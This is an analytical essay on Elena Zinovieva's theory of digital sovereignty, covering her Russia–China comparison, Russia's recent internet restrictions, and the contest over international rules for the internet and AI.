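# Elena Zinovieva on digital sovereignty in world politics

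## Who Elena Zinovieva is and what she means by digital sovereignty

Elena Sergeevna Zinovieva is a Russian political scientist who writes about how states govern the internet and other digital technologies. Her main subject is digital sovereignty, which means a state's control over the digital infrastructure, data, technologies and content within its borders, and its independence from other states in these matters. Politicians in China, the European Union, India and Brazil also use the term, though not always in the same sense. Zinovieva writes in a Russian tradition that closely links digital sovereignty to security.

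### Career and position

Zinovieva is a professor at MGIMO, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, which is run by the Russian Foreign Ministry. In November 2022, when she and Valeria Bulva published *Digital Diplomacy in Russia–Europe Relations*, she was a professor in MGIMO's Department of World Politics and deputy director of its Center for International Information Security, Science and Technology Policy. By 2024, when she published *Cyberdiplomacy amid Sharpening Great-Power Competition*, she was also affiliated with the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. Her 2019 doctoral dissertation was on international cooperation on information security. The main book in English is *Digital International Relations* (2023), a collection on law, economics, diplomacy and education edited by Baykov and Zinovieva.

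She often writes with others, regularly with Sergey Shitkov. Together they have published an article on digital sovereignty in international practice (2023), a book chapter called "Sovereignty as Practice in Digital Age" (2023), an article on the BRICS countries (2024) and a chapter on the regulation of artificial intelligence (2026). She was also the academic consultant for his doctoral dissertation, which Shitkov (2026) summarises in *State Sovereignty in the Context of Digitalization*. The dissertation presents his own views, which differ from hers on some points.

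Zinovieva is fairly open about how far her link with the Foreign Ministry influences her work. In *The Role of BRICS in the International ICT Security Regime*, Zinovieva and Ignatov (2024) remark that Russian academic literature stresses sovereignty "following the official position". (ICT stands for information and communications technology.) Elsewhere she uses the official name for the invasion of Ukraine, the "special military operation", and writes that it made Russia's policy of digital sovereignty "urgent, relevant and necessary". Such passages mix description with advocacy, and when she writes that digital sovereignty "implies" something, she is sometimes reporting what the Russian government wants.

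### The definition

Her fullest statement is *Digital Sovereignty in Russia and China*, an article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. She wrote it with Bai Yajie, a postgraduate student at MGIMO. It most likely dates from 2023, because it refers to the Chinese Communist Party congress of October 2022 and a 2024 article by Zinovieva links to it.

Zinovieva and Bai begin by defining sovereignty as power that a governing body holds without outside interference. External sovereignty is a state's independence from other states, and internal sovereignty is its supreme authority over everyone within its borders. They apply both concepts unchanged to the digital sphere. Both matter in the case of a foreign social network, because its users live under one government while its owners, and often its servers, are subject to another.

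For Zinovieva, a state must also control the outward-facing side of its digital infrastructure so that it can protect itself from cyberattacks and "information influence". It needs its own software and hardware, a developed IT sector with platform companies (firms that run services such as search engines and social networks), and the technology to produce microelectronics, including routers, microprocessors and other chips. A parliament can give the state legal control over networks in a single session, but the industrial requirements take decades and a great deal of money to meet.

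The definition also has an international part, in which Zinovieva and Bai call for international documents to establish sovereign equality in the digital sphere. Sovereign equality is the UN Charter principle that all states have equal legal standing and none may rule another. They point out that several UN texts already reflect it, thanks largely to Russian diplomacy. In the book that Zinovieva co-edited, however, the lawyer Rusinova starts from the position that no existing rule on respect for sovereignty applies as such to digital technologies. She says that scholars who recognise the principle as binding and scholars who deny it agree that states need to make new law. Zinovieva and Bai can accept this if they are calling for such a rule rather than describing an existing one, but then no state yet has the international part of digital sovereignty.

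"Information influence" comes from international information security, the Russian diplomatic term for protecting states from hostile military, criminal and terrorist uses of digital technology. The term covers harmful content as well as attacks on networks, so it is broader than protection from hackers. Zinovieva and Ignatov explain that the Russian approach has a technical side, protecting networks, systems and data, and a political and ideological side, controlling what circulates on them. They add that most Russian specialists treat cybersecurity as part of this larger field. Within that tradition, hostile posts and hostile programs are both threats to the state, and control over content follows almost automatically from this premise, but someone who does not accept it has no reason to include both threats in one definition.

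### Why states turned to it

Zinovieva and Bai write that in the 1990s and 2000s people saw the internet as a space without borders, to which sovereignty did not apply. They say this changed with the Arab Spring of 2011, a wave of uprisings in which protesters in several Arab countries used social networks to organise. In their view, it exposed "the vulnerability of political regimes to external information influences". Many governments then moved to control what crossed their borders through social networks, to prevent "color revolutions", the Russian term for uprisings that Moscow believes foreign powers instigate. Zinovieva and Bai say governments also wanted to protect critical information infrastructure from attack.

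There are two problems with treating the Arab Spring as a turning point. First, the article's own dates show that the policies began earlier. China began filtering foreign content in the late 1990s, Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998, and the Russian doctrine that Zinovieva and Bai treat as the founding document of digital sovereignty is from 2000. The events of 2011 may have sped up policy in the two countries they discuss, but did not start it. The second problem is the word "external", because Zinovieva and Bai offer no evidence that messages from abroad, rather than grievances at home, brought people onto the streets. If the causes were mainly domestic, governments learned in 2011 that their own citizens could organise online, and controls on social networks protect a government from its population at least as much as they protect a country from other states.

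By 2024 Zinovieva had added public demand as a motive for digital sovereignty. In an article on BRICS for the same think tank, Ignatov and Zinovieva write that citizens in most countries expect their governments to protect privacy online and fight misinformation and cybercrime, and that this requires stronger digital sovereignty. They cite no surveys. The claim is plausible for privacy and crime, but governments can meet both demands with ordinary laws and police work, without national search engines or chip plants.

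### Neighbouring terms and "manageable openness"

Zinovieva and Bai concede that their idea of digital sovereignty is "a very broad concept", close in several respects to technological sovereignty and strategic autonomy. Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to make or securely obtain the technologies it depends on, such as chips, software and AI. Strategic autonomy is the EU's usual term for being able to act without depending on outside powers. Zinovieva and Bai do not say where the boundaries between the three lie. Judging by their list, chips and software probably belong to all three and control over content only to digital sovereignty, since a government could have complete technological sovereignty without restricting what its citizens read.

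Shitkov distinguishes technological from digital sovereignty differently, and not quite consistently. He calls technological sovereignty the broader category, which makes sense, since it can also cover machine tools or medicines. But in his definition, the part of it that concerns digital infrastructure falls within digital sovereignty, and in his findings, digital sovereignty depends on technological autonomy.

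Zinovieva and Bai's definition of digital sovereignty stresses self-reliance, including in hardware, which invites the charge of isolationism. They answer it with the phrase "manageable openness". They write that digital sovereignty does not mean restricted access, and that a sovereign state stays willing to cooperate while keeping its independence. In practice, this would mean that a country stays connected and keeps trading, while its government sets the terms and could manage without any particular foreign supplier.

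This ideal is coherent, and plenty of governments outside Russia would accept it, but it doesn't specify how much openness a government must preserve. Zinovieva and Bai describe Russia's ban on several Western platforms in 2022 as a further step towards digital sovereignty, in the same article in which they deny that digital sovereignty entails restricted access. These statements can both be true only if "manageable" includes the power to close things. Shitkov offers at least a standard for judging a particular ban. He argues that states exercise digital sovereignty by regulating critical infrastructure and data selectively, not through absolute control, and that they should look for forms of control that leave innovation and economic growth intact.

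### Data and artificial intelligence

The list that Zinovieva drew up with Bai includes neither data nor AI. Data become central a year or so later. Ignatov and Zinovieva give the shortest definition in her work, describing digital sovereignty as a state's independence in the digital sphere and its ability to carry out the information policy of its choice at home and abroad. They include control over communications and internet infrastructure, independence in software and platforms, national legislation, and participation in international cooperation. They call data sovereignty the "most important element", but a few lines later they call international cooperation "the most important component", so the ranking should not be taken too strictly. Their list omits chip production, which was prominent in the earlier article.

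They define data sovereignty in two ways. A state has it if data are stored and processed on its own territory under its own jurisdiction, or if its laws govern how data held abroad are stored, processed and transferred to third parties. The second definition causes a problem for the rest of the theory. Suppose a company keeps Russian citizens' records on a server in Germany. Under this definition, Russian law governs the records. German and EU law govern them too, because Germany is sovereign over the infrastructure on its territory. Sovereign equality gives no reason to prefer either claim. Shitkov discusses a real conflict of this type, between the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities obtain data from servers outside the country, and the EU's data protection regulation. He counts such extraterritorial laws among the main challenges to digital sovereignty, although under the BRICS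 article's definition they are also a way of exercising it.

Zinovieva writes less about AI. Zinovieva and Bai mention that Russia and China cooperate on it and that rival groups of states are proposing rules for it. Ignatov and Zinovieva list it with communications and cloud computing among the advanced industries that BRICS countries want to develop. The connection with sovereignty is stronger in her work with Shitkov. He cites their 2023 article when describing Russia's policy of technological sovereignty, which includes keeping a register of domestic software, replacing imported IT and electronics, and developing national technologies, including AI. Ignatov (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Conditions of Development and International Policy of the BRICS Member States*, cites their 2024 article for the view that a state cannot separate the risks and benefits of AI from the question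 of its digital sovereignty.

### Do the parts belong together?

Zinovieva's definition combines control over content, protection from attack and industrial self-reliance. A state can easily have one without the others, and there are examples among the BRICS countries, a group that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since expanded. Ignatov and Zinovieva describe Iran and the United Arab Emirates as rather rigid about online content, and the state's role in regulating it in Brazil and South Africa as limited. Ignatov finds that all the members except China have acute difficulty securing the basic hardware for data centres. Iran therefore strictly controls content but depends on others for equipment, while Brazil has the same dependence and little control over content. The United States is the reverse of Iran, because it is home to the largest platform companies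 but its constitution leaves the government little power over what people publish.

Russia itself does not meet the industrial part of the test. Zinovieva and Bai write that sanctions have reduced the Russian IT sector's technological dependence, for example in online education, where the Russian services Stepik and Skillbox replaced the American company Coursera. Russia is doing much worse in hardware. According to Ignatov, its computing systems depend critically on foreign equipment, and domestic production of components lags behind demand. He notes that even China trails the world's leaders in the most advanced semiconductors. If a state needs everything on the list, no member of BRICS has digital sovereignty. The list makes more sense as a scale, but Zinovieva and Bai do not explain how much sovereignty a given amount of each item provides.

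Shitkov maintains that a state without access to microelectronics, cloud services and telecommunications equipment will struggle to keep its infrastructure running, protect its data or resist the legal demands of other countries. On this view, security depends on industry, which is a decent reason to keep the two together in the definition. The same reasoning doesn't apply to content, because a country that allows foreign news sites and social networks is no less able to keep its power grid running. Content is in the definition only because of the premise, from international information security, that foreign speech can be a form of attack.

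Other scholars differ from Zinovieva over who can be sovereign. In *What Does "Sovereignty" Mean in the Digital World?* (2020), a survey of the word's uses, Couture and Toupin found people applying it to many kinds of independence, control and autonomy over digital infrastructure, technologies and data. Belli (2024), in *Digital Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*, defines digital sovereignty as the exercise of "agency, power and control" over infrastructure, data and services, which could include control by a city or an association of users. *Attributes of Digital Sovereignty*, a study from the United Nations University, treats the term as a resource that companies and social groups, as well as states, use in political struggles over networks, and lists hypocrisy among its five attributes. Under Zinovieva's definitions, only the state can hold sovereignty, so a dispute between a government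 and its citizens over who controls their data cannot count as a conflict between two claims to sovereignty.

Shitkov's definition is closer to Zinovieva's but less demanding. He defines digital sovereignty as a state's ability to assert its independent rule and enforce its own laws in digital space, and he includes the protection of citizens' rights, which is absent from the list in Zinovieva's article with Bai. He also borrows the American political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction among freedom from outside interference, control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, and legal recognition by other states. A state can gain in one of these while losing in another. In Shitkov's view, Russia has tightened its control over cross-border flows and strengthened its authority at home, while its freedom from outside interference has weakened. Zinovieva's distinction between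 external and internal sovereignty is too broad to show such a change.

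## Her comparison of Russia and China

Zinovieva and Bai's article defining digital sovereignty mostly compares Russia and China. They argue that both governments put security first and control content at home, but that Russia has done more in diplomacy and China more in technology. The comparison contains few figures and stops in late 2022, so it has to be tested against other research and the events of the four years since.

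### Russia from the 2000 doctrine to the platform bans

Russia's Information Security Doctrine of 2000 was milder than its later policy. Zinovieva summarises the doctrine in *Russia's Capacities in the Global Information Society*, a Russian article from about 2016. The doctrine divides national interests into those of the individual, society and the state, and the individual's interests include the constitutional right to obtain and use information.

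According to Zinovieva and Bai, Russia then set up a national payment system and developed its own search engines, social networks and data storage. It also developed exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, so that a message between two people in Russia need not cross a border. In a second doctrine, in 2016, the government set a goal of ending Russian industry's dependence on foreign technology.

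The "sovereign internet" law (Federal Law 90-FZ) dates from May 2019 and took effect that November. Zinovieva and Bai describe it as the legal basis for managing the internet centrally within Russia's borders, but they don't mention the equipment it required. Pedler (2026) explains in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* that telecoms operators had to install devices that let Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, analyse and filter traffic. These devices can block news sites as well as attacks, so the law made later control over content much easier, whatever its stated purpose.

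According to Zinovieva and Bai, for a long time Russian digital sovereignty did not involve controlling content or limiting access to Western platforms, but the war in Ukraine changed this. Zinovieva's earlier work suggests that the change began sooner. In the article from about 2016, she describes a register of banned websites and laws requiring bloggers to register and companies to keep personal data inside the country. She also notes that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, downgraded the Russian internet from "partly free" to "not free" between 2012 and 2015.

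Sinkkonen and Lassila (2020), in *Digital authoritarianism in China and Russia*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, date Russia's restrictions from 2012 and find virtually no control before then. When the authorities tried to block the messenger Telegram in 2018, the app kept working, while the block paralysed millions of internet addresses, including some of the government's own. They officially gave up the attempt in the summer of 2020. Zinovieva and Bai are right that 2022 was a big change, but by then the state had been restricting content for ten years, often without much success.

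Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024) write in *Digital transformation in Russia* that digital policy in the early 2000s was meant to make public services more accessible and convenient. They say the government later gave more weight to national security and to control over what citizens do online.

### China's firewall and its industry

China began earlier, with the Great Firewall, its system for filtering foreign content. The theory came later, in 2011, when Fang Binxing, known as the "father" of the firewall, presented four principles at a symposium in Changsha. As Zinovieva and Bai summarize them, each country should fully control its own segment of the internet and be able to defend it from outside attack. All countries should have equal rights to use internet resources, and no country should control the root servers through which users reach another country's segment.

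Root servers are the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Zinovieva noted around 2016 that most of them were in the United States or controlled by businesses based there. A government can carry out Fang's first two principles by itself. The other two amount to complaints about the American position, and China cannot put them into practice alone. None of the four principles covers industry, the area where China later did best.

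China adopted a cybersecurity law and a national cyberspace security strategy in 2016. In September 2020 it published the Global Data Security Initiative, which Russia backed. In it, China asks states to respect one another's sovereignty over data, to crack down on the illegal collection of foreigners' personal information and not to transfer data out of other countries without permission. Zinovieva and Bai write that the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, links the networks of the countries along the route and so makes cooperation on security more urgent. They do not discuss what happens to the sovereignty of a country that gets its network from China, although by their definition that country would depend on another state for its digital infrastructure.

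They attribute the growth of China's IT industry to government support and to limits on Western IT giants. The second cause is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that digital sovereignty does not entail restricted access. Subsidies may have been the main cause of growth for makers of telecoms equipment. Sinkkonen and Lassila cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei received 17 times as much state assistance as its Finnish competitor Nokia between 2008 and 2018. But search engines and social networks depend more on users than on subsidies, so the absence of Google and Facebook probably mattered a good deal there.

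### Diplomacy and technology

Zinovieva and Bai credit Russia with "intellectual leadership" on international information security. In their account, China undertakes far fewer diplomatic projects and tends to support Russian ones, but it is ahead in technology and treats data as an economic asset that needs protection.

Zinovieva had reached a similar view of Russia around 2016. She judged it a global power in the military and diplomatic sides of the information society, but only a regional one in economics and culture. By her figures, the internet economy made up 2.8 per cent of Russian GDP, against 5.9 per cent in China. She found no official data on Russia's military capabilities, so she relied on American statements. In one of these, Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, told Congress that Russia and China had cyber capabilities similar to America's. The economic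 half of her assessment has better support than the military half, because officials whose budgets depend on Congress have some reason to rate their rivals highly.

The diplomatic contrast was already fading when Zinovieva and Bai wrote. They report that China became more active in foreign policy as the United States restricted companies such as ZTE and Huawei. China proposed the data security initiative and Russia supported it, the reverse of the pattern they describe. Bezruchenko and Tkachyova (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Global Politics*, repeat a simpler version of the contrast, in which Russia relies on diplomacy and China on filtering. They cite Zinovieva and Bai for it, so they add no independent support.

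*Constructing Digital Sovereignty in Russian and Chinese Media* (Popova, Ustyuzhantseva and Gao, 2025) provides a better test. The researchers took 1,864 Russian items from a media archive, all published between 2011 and June 2021 and containing "digital sovereignty" or a similar term. They found 1,033 Chinese items from 2012 to 2021 by manually searching Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Software then grouped the keywords into clusters, 15 for Russia and 23 for China, and the researchers sorted these by whether they were economic or political, and domestic or international.

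The most popular category in the Russian media was domestic politics, with clusters about blocking social networks, messengers and websites. Chinese coverage focused more on international matters and connected technology mainly with the economy. "Artificial intelligence" was one of its three leading technology terms. The Chinese items mentioned 225 organisations, 104 of them from education and science, while the Russian items hardly mentioned universities. Popova and colleagues reject the common idea that the two countries share a model of digital sovereignty.

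These results support Zinovieva and Bai on China's economic outlook but count against their view of Russia, where blocking was a leading theme of the debate well before 2022. But media coverage can differ from policy, and Popova and colleagues acknowledge that China was until recently stricter in practice, even though its media wrote more about trade. Baidu also operates under Chinese censorship, so the lack of argument about censorship in the Chinese sample is unsurprising. Popova and colleagues also take the larger number of Chinese clusters as a sign of a more unified agenda, which is odd because it would more naturally suggest a more varied one.

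### Security and AI in Russia

Zinovieva and Bai call information security the cornerstone of both countries' policies and see no drawback in this. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, are less positive about the Russian case. They use Belli's checklist of eight things a country needs to understand, develop and regulate AI: data governance, algorithmic governance, computing capacity, connectivity, electricity, a digitally literate population, cybersecurity and suitable regulation. They combine it with the theory of securitisation, which describes how a government justifies exceptional measures by presenting a matter as a security threat.

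They found that in early 2025 only algorithmic governance and regulation were not yet fully securitised, and both were heading that way. They stress that the influence of Roskomnadzor and the FSB, the security service, goes beyond the agencies' basic responsibilities. They expected more restrictions and less room for developers outside the state's control. The forecast has held up so far. A new Russian law puts domestic AI models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* (2026).

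They apply securitisation theory loosely in their classification. They say securitisation is complete only when the state names something under threat, demands extraordinary measures and justifies breaking established rules. They do not show all three for each of the eight items, and electricity seems to qualify largely because Russia has an energy security doctrine.

The figures on resources are more persuasive. Ignatov and Kerimi report a planned 25 per cent rise in the 2025 military budget, to 13.5 trillion roubles, while funding for applied civilian research was due to fall from 458 billion roubles in 2024 to 260 billion in 2026. The digital ministry reported that at least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 and only 10,000 returned, though other estimates of the outflow are much lower. Foreign factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, still made most Russian processors. If security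 spending reduces research funding in this way, it takes Russia further from the industrial self-reliance that Zinovieva's definition requires.

### An unequal partnership

Zinovieva and Bai say that Russian digital sovereignty has come to depend largely on cooperation with China, with the West closed off. They list a joint statement on information security in 2006, a bilateral agreement in May 2015, a statement by Putin and Xi in June 2016 and a broader joint statement in 2022, which also covers the management of AI. The recurring principle is respect for national sovereignty in the information space. In the 2022 statement, the two governments added fundamental human rights and non-interference in internal affairs. As Zinovieva and Bai describe them, these documents set out principles and common positions and do not entitle Russia to Chinese chips.

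In 2020, Sinkkonen and Lassila had already called the technology partnership lopsided. There was concern in Russia about losing talented specialists to Chinese companies, and the Russian government planned to make operators build 5G networks with domestic equipment that did not yet exist. Sinkkonen and Lassila predicted that a deepening rift with the West would drive Russia to adopt Chinese technology.

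Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese AI models, which are cheaper and can run on servers in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Chinese AI chips are taking longer to arrive. The business newspaper Vedomosti reported in August 2026 that systems with these chips might reach the Russian market in 2027, but that companies did not yet expect them to replace the chips of the American firm Nvidia on a large scale.

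Running a Chinese model on a Russian server keeps the data in Russia, and the model's maker cannot easily switch it off. But access to the next model depends on decisions in China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt technology that is already public.

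Russia still depends on Western hardware, and the reduced dependence that Zinovieva and Bai credit to sanctions has not spread to the industry as a whole. Sanctions have cut Russia off from Nvidia's advanced chips, its supercomputers run on outdated ones and it makes no advanced chips itself, according to a Reuters report of November 2026 translated by the Belarusian news site Charter97. A month earlier, the Russian technology site CNews reported that a government working group had proposed allowing foreign AI chips in critical infrastructure because there were no Russian ones. CNews also reported that Russian companies spent almost 75 billion roubles on foreign IT services in the second quarter of 2026, nearly a third more than in the previous quarter.

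### Restricted access in 2025 and 2026

Russia now restricts access far more than it did when Zinovieva and Bai denied that digital sovereignty entails such restrictions. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report from June, describes how the authorities had blocked WhatsApp and restricted Telegram. In a drive for "digital sovereignty", officials were pushing people towards state-backed services such as Max, a messenger owned by the Russian company VK. Since 2025 the FSB had been ordering operators to shut down mobile internet for days at a time in various regions, saying that Ukrainian drones can use it to navigate. In March 2026 an outage in Moscow lasted nearly three weeks. At the end of July the major mobile operators agreed to stop charging for the data that Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max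 Messenger* (2026).

Pedler reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. The count comes from Amnezia, a provider of VPNs, which get around blocks by routing a connection through a server elsewhere. Amnezia has an interest in the matter, but the Russians Pedler interviewed describe the same thing. In some places they could reach only a "whitelist" of approved sites. A whitelist goes further than ordinary blocking because it closes everything the state has not approved, and it is hard to see how that could count as "manageable openness".

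Zinovieva and Bai can be partly defended. Russia is at war, and a shutdown meant to stop drones is as much a military measure as a digital policy. Using a VPN remains legal, and The Straits Times reported that the five most popular ones were downloaded 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier. Putin told lawmakers in April that it was "counterproductive" to focus solely on bans. But the drone threat does not explain why Russia blocked WhatsApp. Also in April, government offices, banks and large online shops began turning away visitors who had a VPN switched on, on the regulator's instructions.

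The restrictions also harm the Russian platforms that Zinovieva counts as part of digital sovereignty. Traffic to Wildberries, a large online retailer, fell by 10 per cent when the VPN rule came in. One man told Pedler that after an attack on data centres run by Yandex, the Russian search and services company, people could not order groceries or a taxi because the alternatives were not on the whitelist.

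Zinovieva had warned about such costs around 2016, when she called Russia's mix of openness and control optimal because online business needed the openness. She gave the example of Egypt, which cut off the internet during the 2011 protests and, by an OECD estimate she cited, lost $90 million. She thought Russia was unlikely to build a Chinese-style firewall, because it would take a lot of resources and Russian internet companies depended heavily on foreign markets. Both reasons have since weakened, the first because operators installed filtering equipment under the 2019 law and the second because of Russia's break with the West.

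The claim that digital sovereignty does not entail restricted access may still be true of the concept, but it no longer describes Russian practice. China at least developed a large technology industry while keeping foreign platforms out. Russia has blocked more and more of them, yet it still has to consider whether foreign chips may run its critical infrastructure.

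## The United States, the EU and the dispute over rules for the internet and AI

Internet filters and domestically made chips don't let a government influence what other governments do online. Zinovieva looks to international rules for that, and they are the subject of her article *Cyberdiplomacy amid Sharpening Great-Power Competition*. MGIMO's journal published the article in 2024 but had accepted it in December 2022, so it mostly describes American and European policy in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine.

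The article applies the norm life cycle, a theory that the American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998. A norm is a shared standard of how states should behave. "Norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others to accept a new norm. If enough states accept it, it spreads quickly in a "cascade", and eventually states take it for granted. In Zinovieva's account, the United States promoted the norm of an internet without state borders, the norm failed, and governments are now competing to replace it.

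### The borderless internet

Zinovieva describes the United States in the early 2010s as the norm entrepreneur of a free internet. As in her article with Bai, she treats the Arab Spring as a turning point. She writes that states and regional organisations have been fencing off their own parts of the network. She also blames openness itself, because online publicity puts negotiators under pressure and rewards risky tactics. Her example is the exchange of nuclear threats between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018. She says both men used Twitter, but only Trump did; Kim had made his threat in a New Year speech. The episode is relevant to how leaders should behave on social media, but has little to do with whether the internet should have borders.

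The best evidence Zinovieva cites is a 2022 report from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, which concluded that the American vision of an open and secure global network had not come true and probably never would.

But "borderless" overstates what Washington asked for. In its May 2011 strategy, which Zinovieva cites, the United States called for an "open, interoperable, secure, and reliable" infrastructure and expected governments to enforce their laws online. It was itself seizing website names under American law at the time. The hope that failed was that governments would leave access to foreign sites and services open, which is a narrower norm than the one Zinovieva describes.

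### Rules for allies, deterrence for rivals

Zinovieva relies on the same think-tank report for her account of American policy after this failure. She reads it as advising the United States to apply most norms only among allies, and to respond to rivals such as China and Russia with deterrence, sanctions and pre-emptive cyber operations. Only the limits on military uses of digital technology would also cover rivals. She presents this as a view that is spreading in Western countries, but the Council does not make government policy. Her reading fits American sanctions and cyber operations better than American conduct at the UN, where in 2021 the United States joined all other members in endorsing a set of norms that apply to everyone.

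She connects the policy with a dispute over attribution, the question of who carried out a cyberattack. The United States wants political attribution, in which a government publicly names the state it holds responsible, to become normal. Russia insists on legal attribution, which requires evidence, and rejects blanket accusations. The Russian demand is reasonable in principle, since governments make mistakes. But much of the evidence comes from intelligence sources that no government will reveal, so a strict standard of proof would mostly protect attackers.

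In April 2022 the Biden administration issued the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a pledge to keep the internet open, free and secure. Zinovieva says 61 countries joined the United States, but the White House counted 60 partners, including the European Commission. She dismisses the declaration partly because its supporters made up less than a third of UN members, which is true on either count. However, Finnemore and Sikkink, whose theory she uses, found that norms rarely start to spread rapidly before about a third of states have adopted them, so a declaration with 60 backers was close to the threshold.

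### The European model

Zinovieva says much less about the EU. She mentions its 2016 data protection regulation, which many countries have used as a model for their own laws. She also quotes Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, who said that strategic autonomy implied neither protectionism nor self-isolation. She cites this and a similar statement by Alexei Drobinin, the head of policy planning at the Russian Foreign Ministry, as evidence that sovereignty need not mean closing oneself off.

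The policies differ a good deal, although the two statements sound alike. The data protection regulation governs what companies may do with personal data and leaves people free to use foreign services. Zinovieva could have cited a closer parallel, the EU's March 2022 ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik.

The regulation also fits poorly with her wider argument, in which a binding UN document is an important step towards a cascade. European data protection, probably the most successful norm in her article, spread without one because foreign companies that want customers in the EU have to follow its rules, and countries with similar laws find it easier to exchange data with the EU.

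Zinovieva mostly treats the EU as part of the Western side. In *Competition of Regulatory Paradigms in Artificial Intelligence*, Ramich, Potemkina and Demina (2026) contrast a liberal model with China's state-centred one, but they also find competition within the liberal model, between the market-based American approach and the regulation-based European one.

### The Russian position at the UN

Russia has been proposing UN rules on information security since 1998, and Zinovieva consistently supports its position. She credits Russian diplomacy with getting talks started and keeping them going. They took place first in the Groups of Governmental Experts, with 15 to 25 states at a time, and then in the Open-Ended Working Group, which was open to all 193 UN members. Zinovieva and Bai also credit Russia with a line in the final documents of the UN's 2003 and 2005 information society summits that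 recognises authority over internet policy as the sovereign right of states.

She wants a UN convention on international information security as the next step. Russia first proposed one in 2011 and has revised the text since. She suggests reaching it gradually by turning the existing norms into law. Shitkov, Polyakova and Smirnov (2025) make much the same case in *The Formation of an International Regime in Information Security*. They argue that mistakes in military matters have such serious consequences that states need precise, formal rules. They accept that non-binding norms help stability by giving states some idea of what to expect from one another, but they think the lack of a treaty weakens the norms' legitimacy.

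In their view, the United States avoids binding documents because it wants no limits on its own propaganda. Western governments say the reason is that the UN Charter and other international law already apply online. They also worry that a treaty that treats content as a threat would legitimise censorship. Zinovieva does not really answer the censorship objection, although it follows directly from Russia's broad definition of information security.

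*Digital Technology and AI in the Service of Diplomacy*, a multi-author report Zinovieva edited around the end of 2023, describes the Russian position on running the internet. In her section on internet governance, she explains that Public Technical Identifiers, an American non-profit subject to American law, coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Russia wants to transfer this job to the UN or its telecommunications agency, the ITU, arguing that only states have the legitimacy and the means to ensure security. Zinovieva grants that the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society also take part, allows an inclusive discussion, but says that having so many participants makes decisions difficult.

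Zinovieva leaves out that the US government gave up its oversight of internet names and addresses in 2016. American courts and sanctions could still affect ICANN, the organisation that manages them, so the Russian concern still has some basis, but less than it did. In September 2022, the International Telecommunication Union elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as its head by 139 votes to 25 over Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister. Governments vote for candidates for many reasons, but the result does not suggest broad support for Russian leadership in this area.

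### Her dates and her count of norms

Zinovieva writes that General Assembly resolution 73/27 of 2018 set out 11 norms and principles of responsible state behaviour, but the resolution lists 13. It drew on the 2015 report of the Group of Governmental Experts, which has 11.

Zinovieva gives sovereign equality and non-interference as examples of the 11 norms, but the 2015 report lists them separately, as existing principles of international law. The 11 norms are voluntary and more specific. For example, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. By merging the two lists, Zinovieva makes the new norms seem mainly about sovereignty, when many of them are about restraint and cooperation.

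She also gives two dates, 2018 and 2020, for the Programme of Action, a French and Egyptian proposal for a permanent UN forum on putting the norms into practice. The joint paper she cites is from 2020, so the later date is correct. She may have confused the proposal with the Paris Call, another French initiative, which dates from 2018. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2022 only welcomed the programme, though she writes that it decided work should start in 2025.

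### Emerging or already formulated?

Early in the article, Zinovieva writes that norms for the digital sphere are still emerging and under discussion. She later writes that no internationally recognised norms cover states' use of digital tools in foreign policy and conflict. By the end, she says that the main norms "have already been formulated" in UN reports and resolutions.

The first and last statements are compatible. Someone has to formulate a norm before others can accept it, so a norm can have an agreed text and still be emerging. Finnemore and Sikkink say that most norms enter international rules or organisations before they cascade.

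All UN members endorsed these norms by consensus in 2021, far more than the third of states whose support usually precedes a cascade. Judged by formal acceptance, the norms are therefore in the second stage, and the claim that no recognised norms exist is wrong. They have not reached the third stage, because governments keep breaking them. Zinovieva thinks the missing element is legal force. But states also break treaties, and the theory does not require a treaty at any stage, so her case for a convention needs another basis, such as the clearer duties it might create.

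### Westphalian and "imperial" order

In the conclusion of their 2023 report, Zinovieva and the MGIMO scholar Roman Reinhardt extend the dispute to AI. They write that Russia wants to strengthen the Westphalian order, in which independent states do not interfere in one another's internal affairs, and to apply its principles to digital technology. They say China takes a similar position, while the United States and its allies want an "imperial" order in which a narrow circle of states writes the rules. Zinovieva and Reinhardt cite the Global Partnership on AI as an example. They add that the United States uses its lead in generative AI to create a technological environment that undermines the Westphalian order.

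The Global Partnership is a poor example because it supported research and made recommendations but could not impose rules. By 2023 its members included India and Brazil, which belong to BRICS, and another chapter of the same report mentions that India was chairing it.

The report's chapter on AI regulation, by Anna Sytnik, Anna Abramova and Alexandra Ulanova, contains better evidence. They write that the United States prefers to develop norms in closed groups such as the G7 and then spread them worldwide. Something like this happened in 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted recommendations on AI in May and the G20 issued principles based on them in June. But Russia and China, both G20 members, accepted the principles. UNESCO's members also adopted an ethical standard for AI in 2021, which the chapter describes, so smaller states have not been entirely shut out.

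The claim about technology is more convincing. A country that builds its services on American models and chips depends on decisions in Washington, whatever the rules are. This gives the United States power without formal rule-making, and equal votes at the UN would do little to reduce it.

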